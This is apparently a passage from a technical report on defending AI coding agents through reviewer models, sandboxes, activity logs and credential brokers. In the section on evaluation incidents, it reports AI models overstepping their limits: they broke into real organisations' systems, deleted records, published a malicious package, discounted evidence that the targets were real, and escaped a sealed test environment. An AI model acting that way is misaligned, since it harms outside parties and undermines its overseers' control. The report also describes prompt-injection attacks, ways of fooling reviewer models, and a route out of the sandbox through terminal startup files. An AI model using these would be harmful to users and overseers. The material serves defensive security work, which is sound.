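The reviewer might therefore miss anywhere from one in 11 to almost one in three overeager actions. This interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic chose the cases. Each case was an action that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the reviewer to notice, the true miss rate is higher.

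In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

**The reviewer missed 5.7% of exfiltration attempts.** With 1,000 cases, the confidence interval is much narrower, from about 4% to 7%. But the attempts were generated for the test, and real attackers can adapt to the reviewer and try again. If every attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 69% of the time. Repeated attempts by one agent are probably not independent, but the calculation shows why Claude Code limits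 how many blocked attempts an agent can make.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks differ from the March test cases, so the 7% doesn't replace either of the earlier figures.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

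OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Most of its actions stay within those limits, but it must request permission to go further, for example to contact a website. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's claim that Auto-review stops for a person roughly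 200 times less often.

That figure shows how much time users save but not how safe the decisions are, since turning off approval altogether would reduce the stops to zero. The approval rate of about 99% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved. It mainly shows that the reviewer rarely rejects what people accepted, and if those people were approving by habit, some of the requests may have been harmful.

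OpenAI's tests on harmful actions are more informative. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data, the denial rate for prompt-injection cases fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional missed actions were too minor to block. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because each company used its own test cases.

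The two reviewers also see different actions and different evidence. The table draws on the companies' documentation, including OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some tool calls that need approval |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
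| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tool results | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code supplies some facts, such as whether unsaved work exists | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| When it stops the agent or asks the user | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three denials in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

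OpenAI's reviewer can check whether job abc123 belongs to the user, but it may read an attacker's text while doing so. Harmful actions that the sandbox permits, such as deleting unsaved work in the project folder, never reach the reviewer. Claude Code has a similar gap with edits to project files.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

Independent researchers have tested both reviewers on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests in April. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that edits to project files skip the reviewer, and these made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised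 actions that it did judge.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The reviewers also blocked some legitimate actions, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they could tell legitimate actions from out-of-scope ones.

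The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool result stated the rule the action broke. A careful person reading the same text couldn't have known the rule either, though they could have asked. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own.

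Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as which environment and whose files the agent could change. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
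| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence from the user stating the task's limits reduced both kinds of error, while a more powerful reviewer model did not reliably help. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so a user's own description of the limits would probably help less.

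Some of the remaining errors come from the design of the reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure. Reviewers given clear limits but no tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had tool results. Withholding results therefore makes reviewers more likely to miss violations when a command identifies its target only by a number. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

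The reviewers were also inconsistent, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Where a reviewer model helps

A reviewer model can compare an action with what the user said, which fixed rules can do only in limited ways. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked it because the role didn't match the request. A rule banning that role would also block an administrator who wanted to assign it.

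A reviewer can also judge thousands of actions a day without getting tired. Whether adding one makes a user safer depends on how they handled approvals before. A user who had turned off all approval prompts gains a check that catches most harmful actions. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command carefully. The August study suggests that few people are that careful, but it didn't test experts on their own production systems.

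Reviewer models are least adequate when a single miss could do severe harm. They can misjudge whether a user consented to an action, give different answers to the same request, and act on text that an attacker has influenced. A reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent, especially if the same company trained both models on similar data.

A deployer can use each control for the decisions it suits. The shop should keep the fixed rule that limits `query_database` to one customer, because checking whether 20417 equals 20731 doesn't require a reviewer. A reviewer model could check whether the body of each reply answers the ticket, which the rules can't do. Staff could approve the few actions that are costly and hard to reverse, such as large refunds.

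Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than security decisions, but the high rate suggests that people read the plans. A user who approves a plan hasn't seen the instructions that the agent reads later, so the agent's individual calls still need checks.

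A fixed rule should block any action that must never happen. If a user tells Claude Code not to push code to the shared server, the reviewer treats this as a reason to block any push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the reviewer may no longer see the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a firm guarantee.

### Is review a security boundary?

Outside researchers have run code on a user's machine despite both vendors' reviewers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

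In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without the reviewer. The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the true success rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to mislead, so its safeguards made more difference. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

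Neither company presents its reviewer as a security boundary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic calls the classifier a best-effort measure and regards operating-system isolation and network controls as the actual boundary. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and as an addition to good sandbox design. OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

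## Sandboxes, network limits and activity logs

A sandbox limits what a harmful command can do once a reviewer model or a person has let it through. The operating system or a virtual machine restricts the agent's access to files, programs and the network, regardless of what the model, the reviewer or the user has decided.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that other defences were unlikely to stop. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would have had little reason to object. A sandbox could have stopped the attack by blocking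 access to either the credentials file or the outside address.

### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the kernel blocks any request that exceeds the sandbox's limits. Every program that the command starts, directly or through other programs, inherits the same limits, so a sandbox, unlike a policy check, also restricts what a script does after it starts.

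File limits specify which folders commands can write to and which files they can't read. A sandbox typically blocks direct network connections except to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections to approved addresses. Deployers can also restrict which programs run, for example by leaving some out of a container. This is less effective for coding agents, because an agent that can run Python can write its own replacement for a missing program.

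### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much the agent's environment shares with the computer it runs on (the host). The ratings in this table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Method | What it shares with the host | Strength | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and all files that the rules don't block | Good | Very low |
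| Container | The kernel, but not the host's files, processes or network unless the deployer adds them | Depends on the setup | Low |
| Container with gVisor | Much less of the kernel, because gVisor handles most requests itself | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up, but not the kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

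A malicious program in an ordinary container may be able to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel to take over the host. gVisor adds a layer that the program would have to break first. It barely slows pure computation, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine has its own kernel, though Anthropic notes that its security still depends on the software that runs it. Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines, can start one in under an eighth of a second.

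Strong isolation doesn't protect anything the deployer shares on purpose. If a developer makes their home folder writable from inside a virtual machine, a script in the machine can delete everything in that folder.

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, uses an operating-system sandbox on the user's own computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

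### Codex's modes and approval settings

Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can read them | Need approval | Needs approval |
| `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit the project folder | Run inside the sandbox | Off by default |
| `danger-full-access` | No limits | No limits | No limits |

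The approval setting can be `untrusted` (Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set), `on-request` (it asks before going beyond the sandbox) or `never`. With `never`, Codex doesn't prompt and must stay within the sandbox, which suits unattended work. The sandbox limits are the same whether a person or a reviewer model answers the prompts.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control, where the user can undo edits, and `read-only` for other folders. Even in `workspace-write`, commands can't change the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which hold its version history and agent settings. The list of protected paths doesn't include AGENTS.md, the instruction file that the malicious library wrote in NVIDIA's test.

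A user who gives Codex network access should also turn on its network proxy, which limits commands to the domains the user has listed. Without the proxy, commands can reach any outside address. A rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it. The proxy also blocks allowed domains that resolve to private addresses, to keep scripts from using them to reach other machines on the company's network. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

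The three modes control writing more closely than reading. A newer system, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a beta, lets the user set `read`, `write` or `deny` for individual paths. For example, a developer can let Codex edit a project but not read the files in it that contain passwords. Codex can't combine this system with the three modes.

### The Claude Code sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. They can read almost the whole computer, including files with saved credentials, unless the user blocks those files. The list of approved domains starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the reviewer model decides instead.

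The sandbox also protects some files inside the project, such as Claude Code's settings and the list of MCP servers to start. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions or add a server that runs outside the sandbox.

If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside it. Some programs need this, but it gives an attacker another chance to get the user's approval. If the user's rules in Claude Code already allow that type of command, the same rule approves the retry and the user sees no prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off.

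The sandbox has made Claude Code safer and less disruptive. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that can do little damage don't need individual approval.

### A malicious script that has already started

Suppose an agent runs a malicious setup script from an unfamiliar repository. The table shows what the script can do under each sandbox's default limits if nobody approves an exception.

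| What the script tries to do | Codex in `workspace-write` | Claude Code with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Download more code | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read saved login keys | Possible | Possible |
| Send the keys to the attacker | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete or alter project files | Possible | Possible |
| Change the agent's settings in the project | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change startup files in the home folder | Blocked | Blocked |

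Both sandboxes would have interrupted the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated, because the script had to fetch its harmful part from a record on the internet. They would not stop a script from adding a flaw to the project's code, so someone still has to review the changes before the code runs outside the sandbox.

The table also assumes that the agent can do its job offline. Setting up a project usually means downloading packages, so a real user would soon get a request for network access. Approving only the package registry keeps the attacker's server blocked, but letting the script run outside the sandbox removes every limit in the table.

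Codex's cloud version avoids this choice by splitting work into two phases. The setup phase can use the network to install packages, and the agent then works offline by default. A malicious package can still contact an attacker's server during setup, but OpenAI runs these sessions in containers that have no access to the user's computer.

### Why both kinds of limit are needed

File limits and network limits each fail without the other. A script that can read the user's keys and connect to any server can send the keys to an attacker, even if it can't write files.

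A script that has no network access but can write to any file can get around the network limit by adding a line to a file that the user's terminal runs at startup. The next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic therefore warns users who loosen the file or network limits to check that they haven't undone the other.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

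Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. If planted text causes the agent to delete a file through an MCP server, the sandbox won't prevent it. Codex asks for approval before calling any MCP tool annotated as destructive, but a malicious server can omit that annotation.

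To cover these tools as well, a user can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic provides. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. But some tools don't work when isolated from the host. Cowork's local MCP servers originally ran in its virtual machine, and Anthropic moved them out partly because some had to reach databases and other programs on the host.

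Software can also act before its own protections start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a command in the project's settings ran as soon as the user opened the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

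### Permitted destinations that accept uploads

A network limit checks where data is going but usually not whose account will receive it. Cowork's virtual machine had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers because the product doesn't work without them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy approved the connection because the address was on its list of allowed addresses.

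Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything anyone can do through it. Its engineers added a second proxy that passes on requests to Anthropic only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, so requests that use an attacker's key are rejected. This worked because Anthropic controls both the product and the service. A company that allows connections to GitHub, where anyone can open an account, can't easily make GitHub refuse uploads to other people's accounts. The company can instead restrict the agent to reading from GitHub, or use a proxy that decrypts the traffic and inspects each request.

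Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the hostname a program gives when it connects, so a malicious program may be able to give an approved name and reach a different site on the same hosting service. Decryption also helps with this weakness.

### Tests that were wrongly connected to the internet

A sandbox also fails if someone sets it up incorrectly. Anthropic tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. In some of these tests, built by an outside partner, Irregular, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

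Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. The four incidents involved seven test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
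- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

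In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. In September, after closer analysis, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. It also stated that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. This claim is easier to be confident about because it doesn't depend on what the models believed.

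Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now expects testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that is told it has no access but finds a working connection can conclude that everything it reaches is simulated.

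Isolation can also fail when it is configured correctly. A few days before Anthropic began its review, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Ordinary users can make a mistake like the one in Anthropic's tests. If a component that Claude Code's sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has told it to stop. The safest way to check whether the sandbox is running is to have the agent try something the sandbox should block, such as creating an empty file outside the project, and see whether the attempt fails.

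### What activity logs record

When a limit fails, the deployer needs a record of what the agent did. Suppose the shop's support agent reads the poisoned ticket T-4822 and tries to look up Dana's orders. The entry in its log might look like this:

```json
{
  "session": "s-7731",
  "identity": "support-agent, for ticket T-4822",
  "prompt": "Answer this ticket",
  "tool": "query_database",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": 20417 },
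  "decision": "deny",
  "decided_by": "rule: customer must match ticket",
  "result": "error returned to agent"
}
```

An ordinary database log would not record this attempt, because the policy check stopped the call before it reached the database. If the check had allowed the call, the log would show a normal query from a program with valid credentials.

Codex can export similar records of the user's prompts, each approval or denial and its source, and the results of tool calls. OpenAI leaves the export off by default, and even when it is on, Codex removes the text of prompts unless the user chooses to include it. This protects private information, but investigators then have to infer what the user wanted using only the tool calls. The sandbox also has to let logs out, since an agent with no network access can't send them to the company's log server.

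### Finding patterns across a session

OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex for its own staff. Administrators set requirements that employees can't override, including one that rules out full access. Codex can connect to expected sites but not to certain others, such as a site for sharing pasted text, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees log in through the company's account, so the logs link each session to a person.

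OpenAI found that conventional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, but not why. When its security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads the session's log and compares the original request with the tool calls, approvals, results and network decisions. The agent then reports whether the activity looks expected, a harmless mistake or a possible attack, and the security team reviews the agent's analysis. OpenAI gives no error rates for this system, so it's unclear how many attacks it would find.

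Reading the events together helps because each one can look innocent. A session might include these:

| Event | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to fix a failing test | Ordinary work |
| The agent runs a setup script from a new package | The test needs the package |
| The sandbox blocks a connection to an unfamiliar site | The package checks for updates |
| The agent asks to run the script outside the sandbox, and the user approves | Some programs don't work in a sandbox |
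| A new program connects to the same unfamiliar site | The update check works now |

The sequence of events justifies an investigation, even though the last event alone hardly would, because fixing a test doesn't normally require a connection that the sandbox has already blocked.

Comparing sessions can reveal more. If the shop's agent requests the wrong customer's orders once, it may have confused two people called Dana Lee. If it does so on 30 tickets in one afternoon, each time for a different customer, someone is probably testing its defences. The policy check denies all 30 queries, but the shop would have to search the logs to see the pattern and know to investigate who sent the tickets.

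### What logs can't prevent

Logs are useful only if someone reads them in time. The earliest incident in Anthropic's tests happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. It had kept the transcripts but had generally reviewed only a sample. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Once it knew what to look for, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

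Anthropic points out that when an attacker's planted text leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An agent's log records the command that started a script but not what the script did, so investigators also need records from the network proxy and the operating system. Strong isolation can make these records harder to get. For example, security software on a company's computers can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators have to retrieve its event logs afterwards instead of watching live.

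To prevent harm, a monitor has to act before the call runs. Anthropic has added monitors to its internal tests that block attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access, end the task and alert a person. In a retrospective check, Anthropic found that these monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The proxy's record of connections to a real package registry would have been stronger evidence of whether it was.

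## Keeping credentials, tool schemas and company data from leaking

By default, the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code let scripts read saved credentials and rely on network limits to stop them from leaving the computer. Deployers can protect credentials better by storing them where the agent's programs can't read them. Tool schemas and customer records need similar care, but the agent has to read some of both to do its job.

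### How secrets come within an agent's reach

Agents usually log in to services with bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. A thief can use a copied key from any computer until it expires or its owner cancels it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

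Developers often keep these keys in files or in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to every program it starts. Many agent frameworks steer developers towards unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). A malicious package that the agent installs can read the keys. In 2025, tampered versions of Nx, a build tool for programmers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The malicious code also used AI agents it found on those computers to search for secrets.

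Tool results can also bring secrets into the context. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found 520 that leaked credentials, 83 of them on purpose. In the other 437, debug messages caused nearly three-quarters of the problems. A programmer might print a key to check that it has loaded, which does little harm when only the programmer sees the output. But an agent's host copies that output into the model's context, where a later question or a planted instruction can get the model to reveal the key.

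Logs can also leak credentials. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents whose host program records every tool call in full, including any credentials in the arguments. If a user later asks the agent to read the log and explain what went wrong, the reply can include those credentials. Secrets also leaked through saved memory and outgoing messages, even when the model had removed them from its visible answer.

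*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends scanning prompts, memory and logs for secrets and removing them. This is worth doing, but a scanner that looks for known key formats will miss an ordinary password. If a key leaks, its owner has to cancel it with the service that issued it, because deleting it from the project doesn't remove it from copies made earlier. Chen and colleagues still found keys in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from 107 skill repositories.

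#### Agents that hand over passwords

An agent may also type a password into the wrong website. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, made-up account details and exposed the models to phishing pages. All seven disclosed some of the details, both when the user asked them to log in at a given address and when the user only asked them to sort an inbox.

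In the first situation, most models leaked less and refused fewer genuine requests when they received a list of the real domains and instructions to check them. In a further test, models had to avoid the fake page and also complete the user's real task at the genuine site. Even the best result was completion without a leak in only 27.7% of runs.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program that runs outside the model and the sandbox and holds the credentials so that the agent doesn't have them. The agent requests an action, and if the broker approves the request, it attaches the credentials and carries out the action.

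#### One database query

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that handles each request in six stages. The prototype covers web requests and remote logins, but the online shop could use the same stages for its database. Suppose Dana, customer 20417, asks in ticket T-4821 where her parcel is.

1. **Registration.** The host opens a session with the broker for ticket T-4821. The broker gets the customer number from the ticket system.
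2. **Capability request.** The agent asks for permission to read orders.
3. **Policy evaluation.** The broker's rules let the support agent read the orders of the ticket's customer. The broker returns a handle, `h-52`, which works for three queries in the next five minutes and only in this session.
4. **Invocation.** The agent sends the handle with the name of a prepared query:

```json
{
  "handle": "h-52",
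  "query": "recent_orders",
  "arguments": { "limit": 5 }
}
```

5. **Execution.** The broker checks the handle and the arguments, adds customer number 20417, and logs in to the database with a password from its vault. It runs the query and removes any credentials from the result.
6. **Audit.** The broker records the request, the decision and the outcome, then returns the result to the agent:

```json
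{
  "orders": [
    { "id": "A-9313", "status": "shipped", "date": "2026-11-30" }
  ]
}
```

The password never enters the context or the sandbox, so planted text that makes the agent print every environment variable will not reveal it. An attacker also cannot do much with a stolen handle, because the broker accepts it only from the session that requested it. These protections assume the attacker hasn't taken control of the operating system the broker runs on.

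#### Brokers in products

OpenAI offers a credential broker for agents that run in its own sandboxes. The sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy outside swaps in the real key when a request goes to an approved address. According to OpenAI, code that prints the variable gets only the placeholder, and so does an attacker if the agent sends the variable to a phishing page. Docker uses the same method in its sandboxes. Because the code never has the real key, it can't use the key in a calculation, such as signing a document. For such tasks, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and offer the operation as a tool.

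Anthropic's hosted agents originally ran code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could expose them by planting text that got Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps the tokens for MCP servers in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls a tool. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that leaving more limited tokens in the container would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them, and that guess could become wrong as models improved.

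#### Choosing a design

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares three ways to provide access.

| Design | What the agent holds | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No real credential | Works with any service and can inspect every request | Adds delay, and no call works if the proxy fails |
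| Short-lived token | A real token, valid for seconds or minutes | The agent calls the service directly | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
| Later revocation | The real long-lived credential | Works with services that offer nothing better | The credential stays valid if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main design because they avoid the bottleneck of a proxy. For an agent that reads strangers' messages, the proxy seems worth the delay, since a program can copy a lot of data in one minute.

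A broker is also an attractive target because it holds so many credentials. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for AI services. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman's design therefore splits the broker into one part that only makes policy decisions about requests and another that only handles credentials.

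Access to the vault needs protection too. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session that uses any vault in it. The API never returns the stored secrets, but that person could still have an agent use them. In an emergency, the owner should cancel a credential with the service that issued it. Deleting it from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it or stop a running session, although Anthropic's system does pass deletions on to running sessions.

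Even a perfect broker can't verify that the agent has a good reason for a permitted request. If the shop's broker allowed queries about any customer, planted text could make the agent fetch Dana's orders for someone else. The credential's permissions therefore matter as much as where the deployer stores it.

### Scoped, short-lived and delegated tokens

A scoped token is valid only for named resources and operations, and it often expires after a short time. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS.

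| Level | What it gives access to | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | Rarely suitable for an agent |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Automated releases for a whole team |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | An agent repairing the staging environment |
| OAuth | What the user grants to a particular application | An outside application acting for a user |

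The PocketOS agent found an account token, though a project token for staging would have been enough for its task. OAuth can also limit which operations the application may perform, but a user who approves every permission on the list still ends up with a powerful token.

Expiry mainly protects against misuse of tokens that people leave accessible, like the one at PocketOS. It does little to stop an agent from misusing a token issued for its current task, because a deletion can take only seconds and finish before the token expires.

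#### Acting for a user

Companies often give an internal assistant a service account, a single login that it uses for everyone. The account needs access to whatever any employee might reasonably request. If Priya in the warehouse asks about a colleague's salary, the personnel system returns it because the service account is allowed to read salaries. The assistant is then a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks it, even though Priya planted no instructions.

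A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent. OAuth's token-exchange standard calls them the subject and the actor. The contents of Priya's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "warehouse-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": 1796461500,
  "exp": 1796461800
}
```

The token lets the assistant read orders for Priya for 300 seconds, the difference between the last two numbers. The order system can apply Priya's own permissions and record that the assistant acted for her. It should allow only what falls within all three limits:

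```
allowed = Priya's rights ∩ the assistant's rights ∩ the token's scope
```

Without the second and third limits, a poisoned email could make the assistant do anything Priya can do. Customers who write to the support agent may have no login, so the ticket system has to supply the identity that a token would otherwise carry.

Ganesan goes further and proposes tying each agent's key to secure hardware so that nobody can copy it. The software that launches the agent, rather than the model, would identify to the hardware the website the agent is contacting. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and approve each high-risk action separately. This would make stolen keys much less useful, but the design lacks a full implementation. A misled agent could also still misuse any service it is allowed to use.

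### MCP's authorisation rules

MCP applies many of these ideas to connections over the web. Suppose Priya's assistant connects to the courier's MCP server, which in turn uses another company's map service. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the process goes as follows:

1. The client asks an authorisation server for a token and names the courier's server as the place where it will use the token.
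2. Priya logs in and approves the permissions.
3. The authorisation server issues a token intended for the courier's server. It should make the token short-lived.
4. The courier's server checks each token it receives and must reject any that someone issued for a different server.
5. To use the map service, the courier's server obtains a separate token. It must not pass Priya's on.

The fourth rule prevents a malicious server from collecting tokens and using them at other MCP servers. It works fully only if the authorisation server can mark tokens with their intended destination, and some can't.

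The ban on forwarding tokens protects the map service as well as Priya. If the courier forwarded her token, the map service could log the courier's requests as someone else's and might not apply limits meant for the courier. An attacker who broke into the map service might also be able to reuse the token elsewhere.

#### Consent for each client

Some MCP servers connect many client applications to an outside service under a single registered identity. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the outside service skips its consent screen because of the cookie, and the attacker gets access in the user's name.

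To prevent this, the MCP server must itself ask the user to approve each client before it contacts the outside service. Model Context Protocol requires the consent page to name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the token. A user who reads the page can notice an unfamiliar address.

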